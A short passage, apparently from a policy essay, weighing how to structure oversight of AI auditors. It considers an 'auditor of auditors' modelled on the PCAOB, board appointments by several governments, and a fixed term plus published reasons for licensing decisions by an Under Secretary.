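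They would prefer an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit body that Congress created after Enron's collapse to inspect and discipline the auditors of listed companies. Like a standards body modelled on FINRA, it could pay higher salaries than the government, but its standards would still need official approval. Several governments could appoint its board, and many board members would come from outside both AI and auditing. One administration or industry would then find it harder to control the body, though Congress would need longer to set it up. A simpler improvement would be to give the Under Secretary a fixed term and require published reasons for every decision to refuse or withdraw a licence.
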